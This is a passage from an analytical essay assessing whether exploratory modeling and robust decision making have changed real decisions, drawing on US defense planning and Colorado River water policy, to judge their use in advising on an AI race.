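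The same researchers replaced the three worldviews with 49 "value personas", which combine different levels of concern for wealth, nature, novelty and rules. This gives a critic many more positions to examine, but it doesn't remove the analysts' judgment. Every persona that relied entirely on fixed regulation had very poor economic results. The researchers trace this to their own formulas, in which concern for nature led to both fixed regulation and a very low limit on pollution. A reader who saw only the results could conclude that fixed regulation is bad for the economy, when the model had tied it to a strict pollution limit.

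Most people affected by a decision have less expertise than these researchers. In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, participants had a median score of 2 out of 4 on a graph-reading test. *The Changing Landscape of Water Resources Planning in England* reports that water companies and consultancies hold most of the technical knowledge needed for complex planning. It warns that advanced methods are open to the complaint that they are a "black box", and that planners can become less accountable when the results are hard to understand.

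Organizers can lower these barriers if they are willing to pay for tools and training. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Integrated Technical Education Workgroup Session 5* (2023) describes a web tool that lets people design and test rules for the Colorado River without experience of the agency's model. The agency also had to provide training, which it describes as necessary for using these methods in its draft environmental review. But testing a new rule is easier than challenging the futures used to test it, because someone who doubts the range of river flows needs data and a reason to prefer another range.

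People also need time to change their minds. *Interactive and Multimetric Robustness Tradeoffs in the Colorado River Basin* (2023) warns that someone who picks a policy using their initial idea of robustness may get trade-offs they did not expect. RDM has an advantage if the organizers allow several rounds, because participants can revise their judgments between rounds. Sriver and colleagues point out that in a full probabilistic analysis, analysts collect all the judgments at the start.

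A single race model can be easier to challenge than an exploratory study. A reader can work out by hand which cost assumption leads to the bad equilibrium in RAND's two-country game. Finding a similar assumption in a study with ten models and thousands of runs would require the code, the sampling ranges, the random seed and the skill to use them. AI coding agents can now do much of the programming, but they can't recover an unrecorded seed, and a small government or campaign group would still need some idea of which assumption to question.

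## The record in defense planning

Defense planning is the closest precedent for advice on an AI race. Planners face rivals who adapt and keep secrets, and they prepare for wars that are too rare to leave a long record to learn from. Since the 1980s, RAND researchers have urged the US Department of Defense to examine many possible wars, so enough time has passed to assess the results.

The public record shows that the Pentagon has commissioned exploratory studies for decades. It contains much less evidence that officials used them, and almost none that a study changed a decision. Officials can use a study, perhaps by citing it in a budget meeting, and still buy the same ships they would have bought without it.

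### From a standard war to many possible wars

Paul Davis, a longtime RAND researcher, reviews this history in *Lessons from RAND's Work on Planning Under Uncertainty for National Security* (2012). He uses his own term, exploratory analysis, more or less interchangeably with Bankes's exploratory modeling. The approach grew out of work on multiple scenarios that Davis and James Winnefeld described in a 1983 report on RAND's Strategy Assessment Center. The center combined war games with computer simulation so analysts could replay a war between NATO and the Soviet bloc under different assumptions. In a 1988 study of the military balance in central Europe, Davis examined how NATO would fare against an opponent that chose creative and stressful strategies.

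Davis points out that a label such as "war with North Korea" covers infinitely many scenarios, which differ in how much warning the defender gets, how large the forces are, what each side wants and how well the weapons work. Davis wants analysts to vary all of these at once, often without treating any case as the baseline.

In the late 1990s he showed senior officials a chart with warning time on one axis and the strength of the threat on the other. The Pentagon's standard case was a single dot on this chart. With the forces then planned, the United States would probably fail in wars that began with little warning. A fairly small force that could arrive quickly with precision weapons would make success possible in many more of these wars, if allies were effective and other circumstances were favorable. An analyst who tested forces only in the standard case would have missed most of this benefit.

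In 2001 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld introduced "capabilities-based planning", which meant preparing for a wide range of challenges instead of a few fixed threats. The main ideas came from work in the 1990s, including Davis's. In *Quadrennial Defense Review* (2002), the US Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), credited the Pentagon's 2001 defense review with a new strategy but found significant limitations in how the Pentagon had worked out what forces it needed.

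### What the Pentagon adopted and what it resisted

According to Davis, the Pentagon adopted much of this work. In one planning method from the 1990s, officials listed possible shocks, such as the fall of a friendly government, and prepared hedges against them. Davis writes that this method contributed significantly to the thinking in the 1997 defense review. RAND developed another method for the Army's leaders, in which fierce critics search a plan for the assumptions it depends on. Davis also considers portfolio analysis well accepted. This method compares sets of investments across several goals and kinds of war. Defense Secretary Robert Gates made a similar case in 2009 for rebalancing spending toward smaller conflicts.

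Davis helped develop several of these methods and wrote the review for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, so he is not a neutral source. Most of his examples also concern a way of thinking about uncertainty that officials can adopt without running a model thousands of times.

The best-documented practical success was in logistics. According to Davis, RAND's work on speeding up the Army's supply of parts had major effects, but he says the more recent logistics projects owed less to methods for deep uncertainty than to plentiful, up-to-date data. An army orders spare parts every day and can soon see whether a new rule works, but it can't learn about major wars this way.

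Davis found resistance among established analytic offices, which were used to large models and standard scenarios that committees had agreed on. The Pentagon's habit of seeking consensus made this worse, because participants were there to protect their offices' programs. He reports that officials' representatives sometimes resisted going beyond the standard cases, while policymakers themselves were more open, though usually only if the analysis helped them decide.

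Capabilities-based planning also went wrong in ways its designers had not intended. Some officials refused to discuss particular adversaries, and often no one chose what to give up to stay within the budget. Davis warns that, in the extreme, such planning becomes a search for shortfalls and "blank checks". This is partly a weakness of the approach itself, since almost any weapon is useful in some imaginable war. An AI agency could likewise justify almost any program by pointing to a future in which a rival is about to overtake it. Analysts can guard against this by comparing options that cost the same.

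Davis proposes a compromise for organizations that need standard scenarios. Analysts first explore widely with a simple model, then pick a few test cases that together strain forces in every important way. In a study of long-range conventional strikes, three cases, few enough for a large organization to manage, tested how fast the United States could respond, whether it could find mobile targets, and whether it could destroy deeply buried ones. But if analysts overlook a kind of challenge in the first exploration, every later study that uses the same cases will omit it too.

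### Stocking munitions for unknown wars

The Pentagon has to stock bombs and missiles before it knows which wars it will fight. In a dissertation at RAND's graduate school, Loeb (2005) criticized the process for buying precision-guided munitions because it predicted demand from a few specific scenarios. The process also did not incorporate cost, so planners could not readily see what they gained or lost by spending more on one weapon. Loeb used exploratory modeling to build an alternative.

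Eleven years later, Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, applied robust decision making to aircraft munitions. They used a fast model that assigns weapons to targets, and put it inside a program that generates possible histories, each a series of military campaigns over twenty years. They then stress-tested different mixes of weapons against many thousands of these histories.

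Speed matters in a study of this kind because ten thousand runs take less than three hours if each takes a second, but 27 years if each takes a day.

The researchers found that a robust strategy depended on both the mix of weapons and the rules for restocking after each campaign. As an invented example, suppose an air force has 600 long-range and 1,400 short-range missiles. A war uses up 500 long-range and 200 short-range missiles, and the air force has time to buy only 500 replacements before the next war. It could buy them in the proportions it has just used or in the proportions of its original stock.

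| Restocking rule | Long-range missiles for the next war | Short-range missiles for the next war |
|---|---|---|
| Buy in the proportions just used | 457 | 1,343 |
| Buy in the original proportions | 250 | 1,550 |

Only the first rule provides enough missiles if the next war requires 400 long-range ones, and only the second does if it requires 1,500 short-range ones. The rules lead to different results even though the air force started with the same stock and fought the same first war. A planner who modeled one war at a time would miss this difference, because restocking matters only if another war follows.

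This finding illustrates what exploration can add. It changed the question from which weapons to buy to how to keep buying them, and it did not depend on predicting a particular war.

There is little sign that *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* affected what the Pentagon bought. RAND describes the study on its web page as a proof of concept, and the study itself discusses how its method might fit into Pentagon planning and what could get in the way. In August 2018, officials amended the Pentagon's instruction on how to set munitions requirements (Department of Defense, 2009), and the change they listed was a new office in charge. This is only weak evidence that the study had no effect, since the Pentagon could have used it without rewriting an instruction, and much of munitions planning is secret.

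The problem has since become urgent. Brookings' *Do low munitions inventories invite aggression?* reports that recent wars have used up about half of the US stock of some missiles, including Tomahawks. According to CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*, the aim is now a "high-low mix" of advanced and affordable missiles. The wartime shortages would explain interest in this mix even if the 2016 study had no influence.

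### The system that GAO reviewed

For most of this period, the Pentagon's official system for planning its forces was close to the opposite of exploratory modeling. GAO's *Defense Strategy* (2019) traces the system to a problem in the 1990s, when each military service used its own assumptions, which tended to favor the forces it preferred. If the Navy asked for ships and the Air Force for fighters, Defense Secretary Rumsfeld had no objective way to compare the requests. In 2002 the Pentagon therefore set up Support for Strategic Analysis (SSA) to give everyone the same starting point.

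Three offices built that starting point for each threat. The policy office described the scenario, the Joint Staff wrote a concept for fighting the war, and the office now called Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE) estimated the number and type of units in detail. The services then ran their own analyses.

GAO found the products "cumbersome and inflexible". Officials said the detailed version of a scenario took one to two years to build and approve. At that rate, a team building one at a time would finish two to four in the four years between national defense strategies. The detail also made a scenario difficult to vary. CAPE stopped building detailed versions in 2012, the Joint Staff stopped writing its concepts in 2015, and by September 2018 there was no detailed version for any threat. Bankes had described much the same failure in his 1992 fable about a combat model that grew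 too large to use.

GAO objected that the services seldom tested the assumptions in their scenarios or considered forces much different from those they already planned to have, not that they used too few scenarios. For example, all four services tended to assume that their units would be highly ready for war, although they were reporting readiness problems that would take four years or more to fix. Adding scenarios would not have helped if the new ones kept this assumption.

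Officials told GAO that the services feared bolder analysis would put their forces at risk. The services also helped write the starting points and used that role to get their favored forces included. The Pentagon replied that the services routinely tested assumptions for internal use. GAO accepted that they did some testing but said important assumptions remained untested.

When senior leaders ordered such tests, the results could be useful. For its 2019 budget request, the Air Force examined how risk would change with different rates of buying F-35 fighters and different spending on munitions and base defense. It found that it could lower risk by holding F-35 purchases steady, rather than increasing them, and spending the savings on munitions. This simple form of exploration produced an answer that a service strongly attached to fighters might not have been looking for. GAO does not report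 whether the final budget adopted this approach.

SSA had little influence on large decisions. GAO cites a 2016 memo in which two of the Pentagon's most senior leaders wrote that wars and major budget cuts, not SSA, had caused the large shifts in resources since the Cold War.

SSA did too little exploratory modeling to show that the method fails. But it does show what happens to an analysis when the organizations that supply its assumptions stand to lose money from its results. AI companies and rival governments would be in the same position if they supplied data for a study of an AI race.

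### What replaced it

For *Pentagon calls for 'urgent change,' but lacks strategic analysis process*, Bertuca (2019) interviewed officials who were trying to rebuild the system. Adam Winkleman of CAPE said analysts no longer wanted a "single-point solution" for an unpredictable future. They were developing several concepts at once, and doing in a month work that had taken years.

Winkleman also said the new work would not be the justification or sole source of any budget decision, because the services would not be open about their analysis if CAPE held the budget over them. Keeping an analysis from deciding budgets removes a reason for the people who supply it to slant it, but the analysis may then have no effect. A congressional staff member told Bertuca that force decisions eventually become budget decisions, so discussion that never led to a recommendation would change little.

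The Pentagon later wrote some of the principles of exploration into its rules. In April 2021 the deputy secretary of defense ordered the department to create an Analysis Working Group to guide its analysts. In a February 2022 memo, the deputy secretary told analysts to include at least one case from a common starting point and to expect others that depart from it. The memo also required them to offer several options, point out key assumptions, and test how results change if new technology performs better or worse than hoped. GAO then closed all three of its recommendations as implemented, but noted that the memo did not explicitly require anyone to keep the shared scenarios up to date.

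These rules bring the Pentagon closer to what Davis wanted, though an analyst could satisfy them with a few cases. The group's budget was also modest. HigherGov's *Analysis Working Group (AWG) Support* lists $4.7 million for 2023 and a request for $4.2 million for 2024.

Most recently, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth scrapped the joint process for approving requirements, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. CAPE and a Joint Staff office will help run a new board that links requirements to money. Davis had complained that separating requirements from acquisition made it hard to plan for uncertainty, so the new board could help. But an analyst quoted in the article worries that the policy office, which writes the defense strategy, may have no voice. The reform changes which officials decide, and they could still rely on one favored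 scenario.

### Which analyses changed decisions

*Effectiveness of the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 2023) gives an example of an analysis that affected a decision. In its work on surveillance aircraft during the Iraq war, the office (CAPE) measured how much drones and other new systems were contributing to operations. The report credits that work with prompting the defense secretary to create a task force that sent more of them, and with speeding up an expansion from about 20 to 100 continuous drone patrols. CAPE was defending its own value to Congress in the report, so it had reason to claim credit. Still, it names a particular decision, which accounts of exploratory studies rarely do.

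In *The Weapons Mix Problem*, RAND's Pernin and Moore (2005) built a tool that calculates the best allocation of weapons mathematically, and their sponsor used it to screen weapons mixes for the Army. Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues (2019), in *Air Force Capability Development Planning*, recommended robust decision making to a new Air Force planning organization, but the recommendation doesn't show that the organization adopted the method.

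| Analysis | Explored many futures? | Evidence that officials used it | Evidence that it changed a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND planning method, 1990s | Listed possible shocks | Davis says it shaped thinking in the 1997 review | No particular decision named |
| Weapons-mix tool, 2005 | No, found a best allocation | The sponsor screened mixes with it | None reported |
| Munitions study, 2016 | Yes, many thousands | None public | None public |
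| Air Force F-35 analysis | Varied a few choices | Part of work on the 2019 budget request | None reported |
| CAPE drone analysis | No, measured real operations | Went to the defense secretary | CAPE credits it with a task force and more patrols |

The drone analysis had two advantages over the munitions study. It drew on a war already under way, so nobody could dismiss its evidence as hypothetical, and the secretary had an immediate decision to make. Exploratory studies usually lack such evidence, so their results are easier to set aside. A few examples can't establish how often results are set aside, and both successes and failures could be secret.

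### Whether the method or the Pentagon is at fault

Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, lists six obstacles to good decisions in the American national security establishment:

- Officials plan the next operation without tying it to long-term goals, as in Iraq, where they gave too little thought to what would follow a military victory.
- Staff remove doubts and qualifications from information as they pass it upward.
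- Agencies keep information and responsibility to themselves.
- Planning teams interpret unclear evidence in favor of the plan they already like.
- Once the services have negotiated a set of scenarios, nobody wants to reopen it.
- Offices that think about the distant future lose support because they do not seem to help with today's work.

Popper, who helped develop robust decision making, thinks it could do much to overcome all six obstacles. But those obstacles would stop officials from using it.

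Overload is partly an objection to exploratory modeling. Popper's second obstacle is worse for exploratory studies than for others because their main result is the conditions under which a policy fails, which busy staff are likely to cut. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which reviewed the Pentagon's analysis, likewise advises that effective products are succinct. The experiments on how people understand scenarios point to the same difficulty. But SSA overwhelmed its users with detail about a few scenarios, so running a single case doesn't guarantee simplicity.

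Davis recommends starting with a model of perhaps 3 to 12 variables and adding detail only where it proves important. This keeps the number of runs manageable. But the services wanted highly detailed scenarios for their own campaign models, and a service that dislikes a result can always say that a simple model left out something vital. Large studies can be abused too. Popper warns that people can manipulate a decision by adding redundant data and model runs until other views go unheard.

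The wish for one agreed scenario is partly an institutional failing, because the services benefit from keeping awkward assumptions out of it. But an agreed scenario also helps a defense secretary divide a single budget, which exploratory modeling does not do well. Suppose ships succeed in 80 percent of island wars and 30 percent of land wars, and fighters do the reverse. If the Navy makes three-quarters of its futures island wars, ships succeed in 67.5 percent of them and fighters in 42.5 percent. The Air Force can reverse those figures by making three-quarters of its futures land wars. This is the problem that led Rumsfeld to create SSA. A shared set of futures would put both services' forces to the same test, but the services would fight over what goes into it. An analyst can show the secretary that the choice depends on which kind of war matters more, but the secretary still has to decide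 which one does.

Defense planning relies on classified inputs, which would hamper a single model too. Officials told GAO that secrecy was a growing obstacle to sharing analyses even within the Pentagon. But secrecy does particular damage to exploratory modeling, because the main defense of the method is that it lays assumptions open to challenge, and outsiders can't challenge ranges of assumptions they aren't allowed to see. AI companies' secrets would cause the same problem, as METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic already suggests.

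The lack of staff is mostly the institution's fault. The number of civilian analysts at CAPE fell by 15 percent between 2011 and 2021, while the average amount of spending each analyst reviewed rose from about $19 billion to more than $30 billion. CAPE says this reduced its ability to analyze whole campaigns. Its staff has since grown from a low of 120 civilian positions to a projected 164 in 2023. But CAPE employs only about a tenth of the Pentagon's strategic analysts. Many of the rest work for services that told GAO they would not normally spend scarce time testing assumptions unless senior leaders ordered it.

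A government that wanted advice on an AI race could fix some of this by hiring analysts, giving them access to secret data and ordering them to test assumptions their employers would rather not question. The budget dilemma that Winkleman described would be harder to fix. If a study had real power over a treaty or a research program, every company and agency that supplied its inputs would have a reason to skew them.

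## The record in water and climate policy

Water agencies leave a better public record than defense departments because they usually publish their models and because people who lose water object publicly. The fullest example is the Colorado River. The US Bureau of Reclamation began using methods for deep uncertainty there in its 2012 Basin Study and settled new operating rules in August 2026.

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people. The 1922 Colorado River Compact divides the river's water between an Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and a Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada). Mexico has a share by treaty. Two large reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, store the water. The rules for operating them date from 2007 and expire in 2026.

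### From a study to a decision

*Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) reports that in the Basin Study, the agency used the ideas of vulnerability and robustness to design and compare packages of measures for closing a possible gap between water supply and demand. The University of Arizona describes two follow-up efforts, including one on the future water needs of ten tribes. But the Basin Study made no decisions and did not require anyone to use less water.

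The Bureau of Reclamation concedes in *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), its final environmental review of the new rules, that two decades of agreements, including emergency drought plans in 2019, were not robust enough to stop the reservoirs' decline.

Planning for operations after 2026 was different because the government had to make a decision. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), an appendix to the draft review, calls this the first decision in the basin to apply methods for decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU) across many resources. The draft review contained more than 100 analyses covering 17 resources.

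Outsiders took part through the agency's web tool. By November 2025 it had 791 registered users, who had created 356 operating strategies. The agency says the tool played a major role in shaping Maximum Operational Flexibility, one of the draft's alternatives. The Water Desk's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* reports that John Berggren of the conservation group Western Resource Advocates helped craft parts of that alternative. Exploration therefore affected which options the government considered, an effect the public record doesn't show for most of the defense studies.

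### What the 1,200 futures contained

The Bureau of Reclamation combined 400 sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs, giving 1,200 futures in which to test every alternative. Each future runs from 2027 to 2060. The bureau's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes the five sources of the flow sequences.

| Source of the flows | Sequences | Share |
|---|---|---|
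| Measured flows since 1988 | 36 | 9% |
| Newer climate model projections | 64 | 16% |
| Past flows with a drying trend and larger swings added | 100 | 25% |
| A sixteenth-century drought | 50 | 12.5% |
| Older climate model projections, reordered to follow ancient wet and dry spells | 150 | 37.5% |

Average flow in these sequences ranges from about 8 to 20 million acre-feet a year. The measured average since 2000 is 12.4 million, and more than a quarter of the sequences are drier than that.

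The agency reports robustness as the share of futures in which an alternative meets a goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month. It says these scores are meant for ranking the alternatives and are not likelihoods. Like any count of pooled futures, however, the scores depend on the mix of river flows in the pool.

One step in building the mixture looks much like setting a prior. Before drawing 150 sequences from the older climate projections, the agency removed 996 of the 5,600 because they exceeded wetness limits based on three of the other sources. It considered the high flows dubious and did not want them to shift the whole set. This was probably sensible, but it is a judgment about likelihood in an analysis that the agency describes as non-probabilistic. The agency also kept all of the newer projections, which supply most of the wettest remaining sequences. It documented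 both choices, so critics can dispute them.

The search for failure conditions was more informative than the scores. The Supply Driven alternative is likely to let Lake Powell fall below 3,500 feet if the river has a ten-year drought averaging less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year. The lowest ten-year average on record, from 2012 to 2021, was 11.8 million. The Bureau of Reclamation points out that this finding doesn't require anyone to decide which set of flows is right.

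That is mostly true, for the same reason that the crossing point in the two-team race did not move when the sampling changed. But the agency placed this boundary at the flow level above which about 90 percent of futures succeed. Adding very wet futures, in which the alternative succeeds easily, would raise that percentage and let the boundary move toward drier conditions. Since the boundary and the recent drought are only 0.1 million acre-feet apart, a different mixture of futures could put the drought on the safe side.

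The agency's bleakest finding is less sensitive to such details. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's summary of the draft, *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026), even large and unprecedented cuts may not stabilize the reservoirs in critically dry futures. Castle, Fleck and four other Colorado River specialists (2026), in their comments on the draft, quote the official in charge of the review as saying every alternative performs unacceptably in such periods. They add that the only alternative designed to work without new agreements misses key goals in roughly 40 to 75 percent of critically dry cases. They wanted the agency to add an alternative that would work. A study built around one best estimate of the river's flow could easily have missed this problem.

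### One demand forecast in every future

The agency modeled a wide range of river flows, but the draft's main results all use a single schedule of future Upper Basin water demand, which dates from 2016 and came from the Upper Basin states.

Castle and colleagues praise the treatment of uncertain flows as novel but call the demand projections "wildly unrealistic". They estimate that the schedule of projected demand is 40 to 50 percent above the recent average. If the Upper Basin takes more, less water reaches the reservoirs, so every alternative looks riskier and the Lower Basin has to bear larger cuts. The Arizona Department of Water Resources adds in *State of Arizona Comments on the Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations* (2026) that the states that wrote the schedule benefit from its bias.

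The agency had tried other levels of demand, from 4.5 to 6.0 million acre-feet a year. The lower levels generally produced fuller reservoirs and smaller Lower Basin shortages. But the agency put these runs in an appendix, and Arizona complained that they were missing from the main conclusions and from the summary table for the decision-maker. Castle and colleagues thought the effect on key measures in dry years did not appear large, but they worried about the credibility of the whole review.

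This example strongly supports critics of exploratory modeling. An official who read only the summary could learn that each plan had been tested against a very wide range of flows without realizing that every test assumed the same demand for water. But the example also helps defenders, because Arizona found the assumption only because the agency had published it, and the state used the agency's own runs to make its case.

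Other objections concerned what the agency measured. The Ute Water Conservancy District, which serves part of western Colorado, noted that no performance measure covered the reliability of Upper Basin supplies. Castle and colleagues wanted an estimate of what shortages would cost cities and industry, since the draft put a monetary value on farm losses but not on theirs. Arizona said that the draft seemed to favor the alternatives with the largest cuts, which makes sense only if the goal is to keep water in the reservoirs. A plan can rank as highly robust because the analysis doesn't measure the harm it does.

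### A clearer dispute

Each basin thought the draft favored the other. Arizona argues that the compact obliges the Upper Basin to let at least 82.5 million acre-feet flow downstream in any ten years, and that none of the alternatives enforces this. The State of Colorado (2026) argues that all the alternatives favor the Lower Basin, that three would cut Lower Basin use too little to keep the reservoirs at safe levels, and that the federal government has no power to rule on whether the Upper Basin has met its obligations. The Central Utah Water Conservancy District says that parts of the draft do not fully reflect Upper Basin conditions. Conservation groups were more positive, and in comments published by Audubon (2026), a coalition called the draft an important step forward because it no longer assumed that the river would soon recover.

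Simple arithmetic with the states' own figures shows when the legal dispute matters. Colorado puts the Upper Basin's average use under the 2007 rules at 4.3 million acre-feet a year. Arizona's reading of the compact requires another 8.25 million a year to go downstream. If the river's natural flow, meaning the flow before anyone upstream takes water, is above 12.55 million, the Upper Basin can keep its present use and still deliver what Arizona demands. From 2020 to 2025 the flow averaged only 10.8 million. With that much water, and ignoring what is in storage, there are two ways to settle the difference:

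- The Upper Basin delivers 8.25 million and keeps 2.55 million, which is about 40 percent less than it has been using.
- The Upper Basin keeps using 4.3 million, and the Lower Basin and Mexico receive 6.5 million.

Between a quarter and a half of the agency's 400 flow sequences have an average below 12.55 million. People on both sides could accept that calculation and, if they trust the mixture of flows, use it to judge how likely the quarrel is to matter. But who should give up the water depends on what the compact means, which model runs can't determine.

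The shared analysis did not produce an agreement among the seven states, which missed a federal deadline in February 2026. *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River* (Myskow, 2026) reported in June that their talks were deadlocked during the river's worst water year on record. The three Lower Basin states made a joint proposal in May on how to divide cuts among themselves, and the agency used it in modeling the first two years. Nobody can rerun the negotiations without the analysis, so we can't tell whether it narrowed the dispute or had no effect.

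### What the government decided

The final review, in July 2026, added an alternative to those in the draft. The government proposed a ten-year framework instead of the rules for about 20 years that it had intended to adopt. Under the framework, it would issue new guidelines roughly every two years, within fixed limits. Annual releases from Lake Powell could range from 5 to 12 million acre-feet, and cuts to the Lower Basin could reach 3 million. The agency would consult on further action if either reservoir was heading below a critical level.

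Snider (2026), in *Interior advances Colorado River plan with ‘draconian’ cuts for Arizona*, called this a cautious approach that might still start a legal fight. The Interior Department (2026) adopted the framework on August 21, along with guidelines for 2027 and 2028. The decision imposes cuts of 1.25 million acre-feet in each of those years, according to KSL's *The first lawsuit has been filed over feds' new plan*.

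Three days later, *Fearing ‘Catastrophic Impacts’ From Water Cuts, Nevada Sues Feds* (Rodas, 2026) reported that Nevada had become the first state to sue. Arizona asked to join the case on October 16 (Casanova, 2026, *Arizona Joins Nevada’s Lawsuit Challenging Federal Colorado River Plan*). It alleges that the cuts would devastate its economy (Myskow, 2026, *Arizona Joins Lawsuit Challenging the Federal Government’s Plan for the Colorado River*). Castle and colleagues had predicted in February that lawsuits were inevitable whichever alternative the government chose.

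Writers on deep uncertainty recommend policies like this one, a framework that officials revisit every two years. Wang and colleagues called in 2020 for rules with built-in points of reconsideration. But the agency says it chose the shorter framework because the states had not agreed on anything longer, so politics may have produced the same design even without the modeling of the 1,200 futures.

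The flexibility also works against one stated purpose of the new rules, which was to make supplies more predictable. A plan that permits releases anywhere between 5 and 12 million acre-feet can cope with most flows because it leaves the hard choices for later, but a farmer deciding whether to plant an orchard learns little from limits that wide.

### London and Louisiana

Supporters of these methods often cite two coastal plans, which worked in different ways.

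The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012, protects London from tidal flooding. It relies mainly on adaptive pathways rather than thousands of model runs. Planners map out alternative sequences of measures, work out how much sea-level rise each measure can handle, and calculate how early they must decide on the next one. The plan's central assumption was a rise of about 0.9 meters by 2100, and the planners checked that it could be adapted to as much as 2.7 meters. In 2023, after a ten-year review, the agency moved the deadline for raising defenses upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. The plan passed a modest test, since officials revised it when the evidence changed. It will be decades before anyone knows whether they are acting early enough.

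Louisiana's 2012 coastal master plan used far more computing. RAND helped the state compare several hundred projects for restoring wetlands and reducing flood damage, using linked models and many simulated storms. But the many projects and storms accounted for most of the model runs, and the planners used only a few scenarios for conditions such as sea-level rise and sinking land. The analysis helped shape a plan that called for about $50 billion of spending over 50 years, which the state legislature approved.

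In 2023, the state broke ground on one part of that program, the Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion, a roughly $3 billion project to channel river mud into disappearing wetlands. Fishing communities opposed it, costs rose, and a new administration canceled it in July 2025. The scenarios had varied sea and land conditions, but not whether a future governor would keep funding the project.

Of the two plans, only Louisiana's can be credited to exploratory modeling. The state needed the models because it had to choose among hundreds of projects that affect one another. London's planners had a slow, measurable threat, one responsible agency, and time to wait for evidence, and a pathways plan suits those conditions even with little modeling.

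### Why national emissions policy is different

Governments have used these methods more to plan local adaptation to climate change than to plan cuts in national emissions. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, a 2024 history by Lempert, Lawrence and others, traces how the IPCC has increasingly drawn on the field's concepts over 25 years, for example in its treatment of unlikely but severe outcomes and of adaptation pathways. The IPCC does not choose policies, so this history shows that the field has influenced how experts describe uncertainty, but not that it has changed policy decisions.

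Emissions policy still uses the older approach. Most of the global pathways that the IPCC collects come from models that search for the cheapest way to meet a climate goal. British governments have relied on MARKAL and its successor, UK TIMES, which find the lowest-cost energy system that stays within an emissions limit. Analysts vary the inputs to such models, but each run assumes one set of costs and finds the best plan for it.

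An emissions target suits this kind of model. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a ministry can add up the whole country's emissions and look for the cheapest way to meet the target. The model also gives a finance minister a cost figure to defend. But the cheapest plan depends on forecasts of technology costs, and the published forecasts for solar power were badly wrong.

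Costa Rica is an exception. RAND and the University of Costa Rica tested the country's plan to decarbonize by 2050 across many futures and estimated a net benefit of about $41 billion. But the government announced the plan in 2019, before the study came out in 2020, so the study could influence how Costa Rica carried out the plan but can't have been the reason for adopting it.

### Who writes the success stories

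The people who ran these studies wrote most of the published accounts of them. Lempert and colleagues report that the Californian water agency chose a revised plan that failed in 25 of the 200 futures, compared with 120 for the original. They say the analysis built support for the plan even among people who doubted climate change, and that many other water agencies have since begun to use RDM. They also say their terrorism insurance study contributed significantly to the debate in Congress, which renewed the guarantee. These claims may all be true, but RAND ran both studies, and Congress might have renewed the guarantee anyway.

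The Bureau of Reclamation also has a stake in the work it is evaluating. Its appendix infers from the number of people using the web tool that many of them gained valuable knowledge, but nobody appears to have tested whether they did.

Studies that officials ignored are also less likely to be published. Suppose 20 of 100 studies influence a decision, and analysts write up 80 percent of those successes but only 10 percent of the failures. Readers will find 16 successes and 8 failures, and will conclude that the method works two times out of three instead of one time in five.

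The Colorado case is better evidence than most because federal law required the agency to publish its analysis and invite comments before anyone knew the outcome. Opponents wrote long critiques, which the agency posted on its website. This is the best-documented case, which is probably part of why it is also one of the least favorable to exploratory modeling.

### Conditions that an AI race lacks

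The methods got as far as they did on the Colorado because the agency and the states had long used the same simulation of the river and could check it against flow records going back to 1906. Their arguments about demand or starting levels were about inputs to a model that both sides understood. Rival AI developers have no such model, and the published race models disagree about basic matters such as whether one side's restraint can influence the other.

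The Colorado River analysis also had a reader who could act on it. The Secretary of the Interior controls deliveries to the Lower Basin and had to act before the old rules expired. No official can impose a slowdown on both American and Chinese AI developers, but a government can regulate companies in its own country. A government setting a threshold for reporting large training runs could publish its assumptions, take comments from the companies, and revise the threshold every two years, much as the agency plans to do for the river.

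Revision works on the Colorado because reservoirs fall slowly and anyone can read the water level. An AI race has no agreed measure, since candidates such as training compute and pretraining loss each leave out some of what makes a system powerful. The race may also move too fast for a two-year revision cycle.

Even with all these advantages, the Colorado states ended up in a lawsuit, because the analysis did not settle who would have to give up water. Rival powers in an AI race would face a similar question about who has to slow down, and no court could make the loser comply.
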